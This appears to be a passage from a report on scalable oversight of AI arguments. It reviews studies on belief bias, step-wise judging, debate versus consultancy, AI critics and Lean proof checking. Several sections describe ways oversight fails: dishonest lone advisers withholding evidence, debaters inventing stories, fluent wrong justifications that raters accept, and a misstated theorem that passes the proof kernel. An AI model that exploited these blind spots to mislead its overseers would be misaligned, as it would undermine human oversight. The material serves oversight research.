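People are also more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students two premises, usually inside a short passage of prose, and asked whether a conclusion had to follow. One argument had the premises that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

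The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed logically. Before the third experiment, the researchers told students twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage. The students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

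Many psychologists took such results to mean that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. In the first experiment, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but accepted both equally often when it was believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) re-examined this idea with data from 22 studies and 993 people. It used *signal detection theory*, which measures how well someone can distinguish two things separately from how readily they say yes. On average, a believable conclusion made people readier to accept any argument but didn't change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. The effect varied between people and seemed to depend partly on how well they reasoned.

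A reviewer who dislikes an AI's conclusion may catch more bad arguments only by rejecting more arguments of every kind, so a hostile reviewer may not be more accurate. An overseer could reduce the bias by judging a step before learning what the AI recommends. For the filter memo, the overseer would decide whether a laboratory result carries over to the plant without knowing whether the memo recommends the filter. But people will still have opinions about the step itself.

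### How mathematicians check proofs

Mathematicians check inferences as part of their job, but even they sometimes disagree about whether a short proof is valid. Inglis and Alcock (2012) found such disagreement in *Expert and novice approaches to reading mathematical proofs*, which recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the text. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason why one line followed from another.

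Experts seem to read longer texts closely too. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports on experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers and the proofs inside them, and finds no evidence that the experts skimmed first. Reading this closely takes time, so an overseer with hundreds of steps to check couldn't do it for all of them.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most did not change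 their minds.

That result is a difficulty for debate, which relies on a judge responding when an opponent points out a flaw. It also differs from the card puzzle, where a good argument usually convinced people. But the mathematicians may have understood the objection and considered it minor. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity, so an overseer should say in advance how much detail a step needs.

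Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew colleagues might judge them differently. The disagreement over the calculus argument therefore probably reflects how mathematicians judge borderline cases more than how they judge ordinary proofs. We also can't infer from agreement on valid proofs how often mathematicians would catch an error in a convincing false one.

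Knowing who wrote an argument may also affect how people judge it. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments, and they evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether a colleague or a student had supposedly written them. By contrast, Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether they trusted or distrusted the source. They expect a source's status to affect how much effort people put into understanding its reasons, but not how people rate those reasons after a given amount of effort. A reviewer might therefore accept arguments from an AI with a good record simply because the reviewer spends less time on them.

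### Errors planted in research papers

A more realistic test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer reports. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

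The researchers had randomly assigned reviewers to one of two kinds of short training or to a control group, but training made little difference. The average across all reviewers rose only to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors.

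Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, because someone who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop writing. An overseer of an AI's argument could stop there too. But finding at least one error is harder when an argument contains a single false claim than when a paper contains nine major errors. A reviewer with the same 29% chance of finding that claim would miss it about seven times in ten.

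Searching a whole paper is also harder than judging one step that somebody has already picked out.

### Judges who see only one step

The research organisation Ought tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one piece of it (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). In the experiment, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but its probability of being true had to be at least 90% or at most 10%. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

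Each judge saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the full review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 with true conclusions and 25 with false ones. People who saw only the main claim gave true and false claims the same median probability of 50%, so they couldn't tell which were true.

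The researchers gave each step one number by combining its estimates. They accepted the whole argument only if every step's number was above a set minimum, so the verdict depended on the weakest step.

The method flagged some false arguments. At least a quarter of the judges gave some step a very low probability in nine of the arguments for false claims, compared with only one of the arguments for true claims. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the overall results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. They could use a low percentile, which gives the most doubtful judges the final say, or the median. Three of the settings they tried gave these results:

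| Estimate used for each step | Minimum to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every argument would have given 51% correct verdicts. Judges were correct 69% of the time when the argument was split into smaller claims, and 65% of the time when they were shown the main claim and its supporting quotes. That is a difference of two arguments, and Ought does not claim that it is real. The researchers also chose the settings after seeing the data, so the first row probably overstates how well the method would do on new arguments.

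Most judges leaned towards accepting steps. The average estimate for a claim was usually above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. That is probably why settings that relied on the most doubtful judges did better.

### What a step loses without its context

Some quotes meant something different in the full review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which a judge could easily take to mean teenagers. Ebert was describing immature people in their twenties, and the review mentioned that one was a college graduate. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text, Ought describes the pattern as

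P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The quote seems to be good evidence for the claim only when it is read without the rest of the review. The second expert often couldn't rebut it with a short quote, because the evidence against the claim was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and each rebuttal had room for only about 200.

Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. Another claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the political statement, the ban and the reviewer's pleasure that the film was spreading. They could all be true without the conclusion following, because the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic view of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes, and no quote stated what the argument had left out.

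Ought examined nine false claims that had passed. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. Some steps had been too complex in eight, so splitting the argument had not made every step easy to judge. Some true claims failed because the evidence was too indirect to convey in a few short quotes. For example, a critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

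The experiment was exploratory. Ought's staff wrote the arguments, chose claims that suited the method, and changed the instructions slightly during the experiment. The results don't rule out that judging single steps can work, and better rebuttals might have prevented several of the mistakes. But the arguments had only about four steps each, and the texts were a page long. An AI's argument about a code change would usually have more steps and depend on more context.

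### Explanations that people can check

AI systems usually justify their answers, and the justification could give people the context they need to judge the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that a justification improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify, so even an accurate explanation of how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Problems in the class NP also have solutions that are quick to check, even if they may be slow to find. The person can then accept correct answers quickly and spend their time on the mazes where the path fails. But checking the path may only confirm that there is a way through, since a path that crosses a wall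 doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Most explanations in earlier experiments described the AI's method. For example, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show how much weight it gave to age and previous arrests, but a judge can't learn from those weights whether this defendant will reoffend. A quote from a trusted source, by contrast, can be enough to settle a factual question.

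Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They looked for *complementary performance*, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed it, but 21 of the other 24 did not. In the remaining three, people did better with the AI's help, but they improved just as much when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

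The pattern is striking, but they sorted the studies after the results were known. They acknowledge that whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of degree, so sorting borderline cases takes judgement. A stronger test would classify the explanations before running the experiment.

The theory does explain why an explanation can speed people up and mislead them at the same time. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people worked faster with a language model's explanations than with search results, but they tended to accept explanations that were convincing and wrong. A fluent explanation gives people reasons to believe an answer, but those reasons are claims that also need checking. For example, the overseer has to trust the filter memo's claim that the filter passed a rigorous test unless the memo includes the page with the lead readings and flow rate, so that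 they can compare those figures with the plant's.

### More accurate models and harder errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call *error verifiability*. A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This divides the answers into four groups:

- **TP:** right answers that the rater accepted
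- **FN:** right answers that the rater rejected
- **TN:** wrong answers that the rater rejected
- **FP:** wrong answers that the rater accepted.

For each group, *v* is the share of answers that raters judge correctly when they can see the justification. The overall score is the average:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = (*v*<sub>TP</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FP</sub>) / 4.

The score gives equal weight to a rater's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, so a rater can't score well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything will also be right 90% of the time but will score only 0.5, the same as random guessing.

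In one study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Half of the 40 answers were right. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with the AI's justification. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them.

With 152 judgments of each kind, that difference is only about four judgments, so it doesn't show that justifications do harm. It suggests that they added little for students who could often solve the problems themselves. Three AI models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justifications. An overseer who can't solve the problem may be more like those models than like the students, but nobody tested such people here.

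For the larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI raters in place of people. These raters agreed moderately with the students, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI raters might also share some human weaknesses. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that an argument's subject matter affects models' logical judgments as well as people's.

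Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, mostly because of their wrong answers. Tulu 3.1, a small open model, became up to 56 percentage points more accurate on school mathematics during its later training, while its verifiability changed little. In one stage, which trains a model to write the responses people prefer, its verifiability score on wrong answers that raters had at first accepted fell from 0.717 to 0.602. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage made all the responses more fluent, including the wrong ones.

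Another possible reason is that a stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining wrong answers are mostly on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to find the mistake. The measure accounts for difficulty only by separating the answers that raters judged correctly at first from the rest. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare different models' justifications for the same wrong answer. Under either explanation, the errors that a better model still makes are harder for an overseer to see.

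Many people may rely on poor quality to spot an AI's errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who had come across false statements from an AI, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. A well-written error would not have this sign, and the survey could include only errors that people had noticed.

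Changing the style of a justification did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. On school mathematics, each change lowered the score. Adding doubtful wording only to the answers with the lowest model confidence worked no better than adding it to every answer.

New information did help, though the gains were modest and measured by AI raters. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because the reader got something to check the answer against.

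### How finely to split an argument

As with the small multiplication tests described earlier, splitting an argument into smaller steps helps only if people judge the smaller steps better. Suppose that each step in a chain has its own judge, who accepts a true step with probability *t* and a false one with probability *f*, independently of the others. If all *n* steps are true, the whole argument passes with probability *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. If exactly one is false, it passes with probability *t*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*f*. A sound argument is therefore

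*t*<sup>*n*</sup> / (*t*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*f*) = *t* / *f*

times as likely to pass as one with a single error, however many steps there are.

Suppose judges accept a correct step with probability *t* = 0.9 and a flawed step with probability *f* = 0.3, and an argument passes only if they accept every step. The ratio *t*/*f* is 3, so if the argument was equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, passing raises the probability that it is sound to 75%, whether it has one step or ten. But a sound argument passes 90% of the time with one step and only 35% of the time with ten. If judges are no better at small steps than at large ones, splitting an argument makes them reject more sound arguments without making a pass stronger evidence of soundness.

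Having more people judge each step can help. If three people judge each of the ten steps and the majority decides, *t* rises to 0.97 and *f* falls to 0.22. The ratio becomes 4.5, and a sound argument passes about 75% of the time. But this takes thirty judgments and works only if people make different mistakes. Belief bias and missing context can lead most judges to the same wrong answer, as they seem to have done with the film reviews.

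An overseer should therefore stop splitting an argument when a step is small enough to check but still includes the material that could change its meaning. For the claim about lead in the filter memo, a judge who saw only "the filter removed enough lead in the laboratory, so it will at the plant" would have to go by how plausible that sounds. The judge also needs the flow rates in the test and at the plant, and a way to ask for anything else that is missing. If several judges are available, most should check the steps that the conclusion depends on or that are disputed, and the overseer should ask those who reject a step for their reasons before counting votes.

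## Experiments with AI help for human judges

A person checking an argument needs to look at the right step and have enough context to judge it. AI systems can help with both by debating each other, listing possible flaws in the argument or suggesting facts to look up. But their help may simply make people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is usually right, that agreement raises people's accuracy, so a good trial has to measure how accurately people judge when the AI is wrong.

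### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters could read a story about 28,000 characters long, and each argued for a different answer, only one of which was right. The judge couldn't read the story. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters from it per turn, and the software highlighted exact quotes so that the judge knew they were genuine.

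The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the debaters and advisers were students on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. On average, debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 instead of 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% instead of 5.8%).

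In a consultancy, a single adviser can keep quiet about evidence for the other side. In 52% of consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence but may not think to do so. In 46% of debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater left important evidence unused, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. A quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts lasted only one round, so neither side could answer the other.

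Judges also stated how likely each answer was, and received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Someone who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by skipping the conversation. They could be right 74% of the time and still score this badly because the formula punishes confident mistakes. A judge who gives the right answer only a 5% chance scores −4.3.

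When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 offered far fewer new quotes than people did. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, since judges were right more often when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

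The judges' confidence was also useful for deciding which verdicts to check. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and spend the remaining time on the rest.

### What the quotes did

A verified quote leaves the judge much less to check, because the software has already confirmed that the words appear in the story. The judge only has to decide whether they support the answer. Without a verified quote, the judge has to decide whether the debater is describing the story honestly.

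Khan and colleagues tested how quotes affected the accuracy of AI judges. The judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, and least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because the one defending the wrong answer could then invent a different story. Adding free-form argument to the quotes made judges less accurate, since it gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead.

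Showing people only quotes would be risky. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, quotes misled judges who couldn't see the surrounding text, and the opposing expert could reply only with more quotes. A debater who can also explain the context has a better chance of correcting a misleading quote. But the debater still has to find the right passage. In Khan and colleagues' human trials, wrong verdicts most often resulted from a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater chose quotes poorly.

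### Debates on questions people have opinions about

An overseer often has a prior opinion about an AI's conclusion, whereas judges have none about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used factual claims about Covid-19, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged each claim true or false before and after a three-round exchange with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly assigned answer.

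Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Participants with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Those with mainstream views finished 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

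People who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a lone adviser argued against it.

| Trial with human judges | Who argued | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |

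In all of these trials, the lone adviser was wrong about half the time, which is much worse than most AI systems that people would choose to consult. In the Covid-19 trial, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would be

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%,

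slightly higher than after a debate. Simply accepting every answer would do better still, at 75%.

The trials are therefore good evidence that an opponent protects people from a dishonest adviser. They don't show that debate is better than asking an AI that is usually right and sincerely trying to help.

### Trials with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so researchers have used them to test debate on more tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it on nine, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were mostly weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When only the debaters could read the source text, judges did better with debate than alone, but better still when they could read the text themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information,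 debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

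In Khan and colleagues' trial, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies, in which they heard from a lone adviser, and 48% unaided. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because this helped the honest side more, but less accurate when lone advisers were more persuasive. This fits the results of the human trials, where debate helped judges when it used skilled human debaters or GPT-4 Turbo's selected arguments, but not when it used the less skilful GPT-4.

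AI judges are an imperfect guide to human ones. Khan and colleagues' models were overconfident, while the people were underconfident after debates. The models also favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. In the Covid-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of individual participants and let the debaters see them. Rahman and colleagues consider such judges promising for oversight, but judges that are right more often than the people they simulate are poor predictors of those people's mistakes.

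### Critics that list possible flaws

An AI critic reads a finished argument and lists what may be wrong with it. If it objects that a summary leaves out a character's death, the reader only has to check the summary for it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an early success from 2022, when Saunders and colleagues showed people AI-written criticisms of summaries and they found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

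But summaries are fairly easy to check, and counting flaws doesn't show how much time people lose on mistaken objections. To measure that, researchers need arguments with known errors. For this reason, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had contractors put subtle bugs into AI-written code, and used the results to train a critic.

FindTheFlaws extends the idea to long solutions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors in most of the flawed ones. The science set has 191 difficult questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. The experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. Five models available in early 2025 judged each solution and named any error they found.

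| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | First error correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% |

The last column is the share of all flawed solutions. These models caught many flawed solutions partly because they rejected so many solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected about 256 of the 382 solutions and correctly identified the first error in about 125. For at least half of its rejections, a reviewer would therefore have checked the wrong step or a correct solution.

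That probably overstates the problem a little, because it isn't always clear which step contains the first error. A model that could compare the correct and flawed solutions agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time. Newer models would also very likely do better. But a critic's usefulness depends on whether it identifies the right error, and how often its verdicts are correct can be a poor measure of that. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the best models at separating correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

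The critics did better than a human expert on some subjects. On difficult medical questions, o3-mini named the same problem as the reference clinician in 66% of flawed answers, while another clinician did so in 34%. Clinicians often disagreed on these questions, which may partly explain the lower human figure. But in Lojban, a human expert named 87% of the errors and the best model named 72%.

Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. In one set of explanations of computer programs, every explanation was right about whether the program worked but contained a mistake. The best model identified the recorded mistake 24% of the time, and a human programmer did so 26% of the time. These figures may be low partly because different reviewers noticed different mistakes. Still, when a critic reports no mistakes, an overseer shouldn't treat that as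 evidence that every step is sound, even if the conclusion is true.

False alarms matter less when the objection is easy to check, such as one about the flow rate in the filter memo's laboratory test. A vague objection to the laboratory's methods could take up the whole half hour.

### Help that brought no overall benefit

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of this result. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

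Recchia and colleagues ran two studies on surgery or medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, subjects that most participants knew little about. The AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They gave an initial answer, chatted with the AI and then answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the chat, but people would have done better by accepting the AI's initial answer every time.

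The two-sided arguments made no significant difference overall. People who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. They did better on the questions the AI got wrong, and they moved less towards its answer in general. Overseers want this kind of benefit, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The probabilities these participants gave were also less accurate on average, because the AI was right 75% of the time, which justified being fairly confident in its answers.

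People reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lied consistently or was consistently mistaken.

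The second study was closer to the overseer's problem. The researchers assigned 106 freelancers to two groups, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final answer. One group also received a list of about six points to check, which GPT-4 had written and ranked by priority. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, for example, the list put the exact meanings of two verbs first.

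People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each right answer and could spend longer on a question. But that wave had only 39 people, so it is hard to know whether these changes were the reason.

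The list made people slightly less willing to accept GPT-4's right answers and no more willing to reject its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- The list may have distracted people from their own line of enquiry.
- Many of its suggestions were weak. Experts thought that only about 40% of them, and half of the high-priority ones, would help a non-expert's research.
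- The subjects may have been too hard to learn in 20 minutes, even with good directions.

The second reason seems especially important. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six items on the list was likely to lead a reader towards the right answer, but often fewer than half were useful in this way. Someone with limited time could easily spend it on the unhelpful items. This fits with the finding that models are poor at predicting their own cruxes, although that research was about forecasts.

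Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and each one that a reader confirms can make the whole answer seem more credible. An overseer of the filter memo could confirm the supplier's delivery record and the amount of old stock, and feel surer that the filter removes lead.

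Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without AI, and were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, but two others did worse than almost everyone. This suggests that how people used their research time mattered a lot, though ten people are too few to show that AI help was useless.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers. When they wrote, they knew of no published trial in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by consulting a modern AI that chose its own answer. They recommend such consultation as the standard comparison, because it shows whether a method gives people any benefit beyond agreeing with an AI that is usually right.

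### Asking an AI which research argument is better

An overseer might also want an AI to judge arguments that nobody can settle by looking up a fact. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test had 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human.

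With only 92 pairs, someone choosing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any skill.

The test is a limited measure of good judgement. Baig and colleagues explain that it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and that a proposal the researchers liked may still fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that people seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. With more time, both might choose differently.

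For now, people shouldn't use a model's ranking of two safety proposals to decide which one to review carefully. A critic model could still help by pointing out a specific mistake in either proposal, such as an experiment without a control group, because a person can check that without trusting the model's judgment about which proposal is better.

### Choosing help for an overseer

An opponent that can produce verified evidence seems to direct people's attention best, if it is skilled enough to find that evidence. Arguments for both sides may also help people notice when an AI is wrong. A critic can be useful when its objections are specific and quick to check, but its false alarms use up some of the limited checking people can do. A lone adviser mostly makes people more likely to agree with whatever it argues for, and a list of checks from the same AI did nothing to correct this.

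Before adopting any of these tools, an organisation should test it on a mix of sound arguments and arguments with known errors. It should measure how often reviewers find the real error, how often they reject a sound argument, and how long they take, then compare these results with those of reviewers who see only the AI's answer and reasoning. For the filter memo, the overseer should write down a probability for each claim before reading the AI's recommendation, then have a different AI argue against the memo and cite the page that supports each objection.

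## What people still check when a computer verifies the proof

Debate, spot checks and AI critics all leave a person to judge at least one inference. In mathematics, a computer can now check every inference, so nobody has to read a proof before accepting its conclusion. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant to prove.

### How a proof assistant works

A *formal proof* is a sequence of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, which needs only one rule: if *A* and "*A* implies *B*" both appear earlier, *B* can come next. In their articles, mathematicians skip most of the steps and expect readers to fill them in.

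A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A person or an AI writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language. A large part of Lean expands these into a complete formal proof, and a smaller part, the *kernel*, checks every inference. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's design does not rely on the larger part being correct. If that part makes a mistake, or if someone tampers with its output, the kernel should reject the result. Every proof has to pass the same check, even if its author is careless or dishonest.

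New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Translating an ordinary proof into formal language used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

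Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and nobody needs to. But an overseer who wants to rely on a formal proof still needs someone to check four things:

- the formal statement of the theorem
- every definition that the statement uses
- the axioms and other assumptions that the proof relies on
- the kernel, and whether it really accepted this proof.

The result depends on all four. The list leaves out definitions that appear only inside the proof, because a mistake in one of them can't change what the final statement means.

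### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it in Lean. For even numbers *N* from 6 up, the correct statement is that there are primes *p* and *q* with

*p* + *q* = *N*.

The altered version in effect asks for primes with

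(*p* + *q*) − *N* = 0.

Goldbach's conjecture requires two primes that add up to a given even number, while the altered version requires that their sum minus that number equal 0. In school arithmetic, these are the same. But in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered version for every even number from 6 up, and the proof is trivial. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the altered statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one of them.

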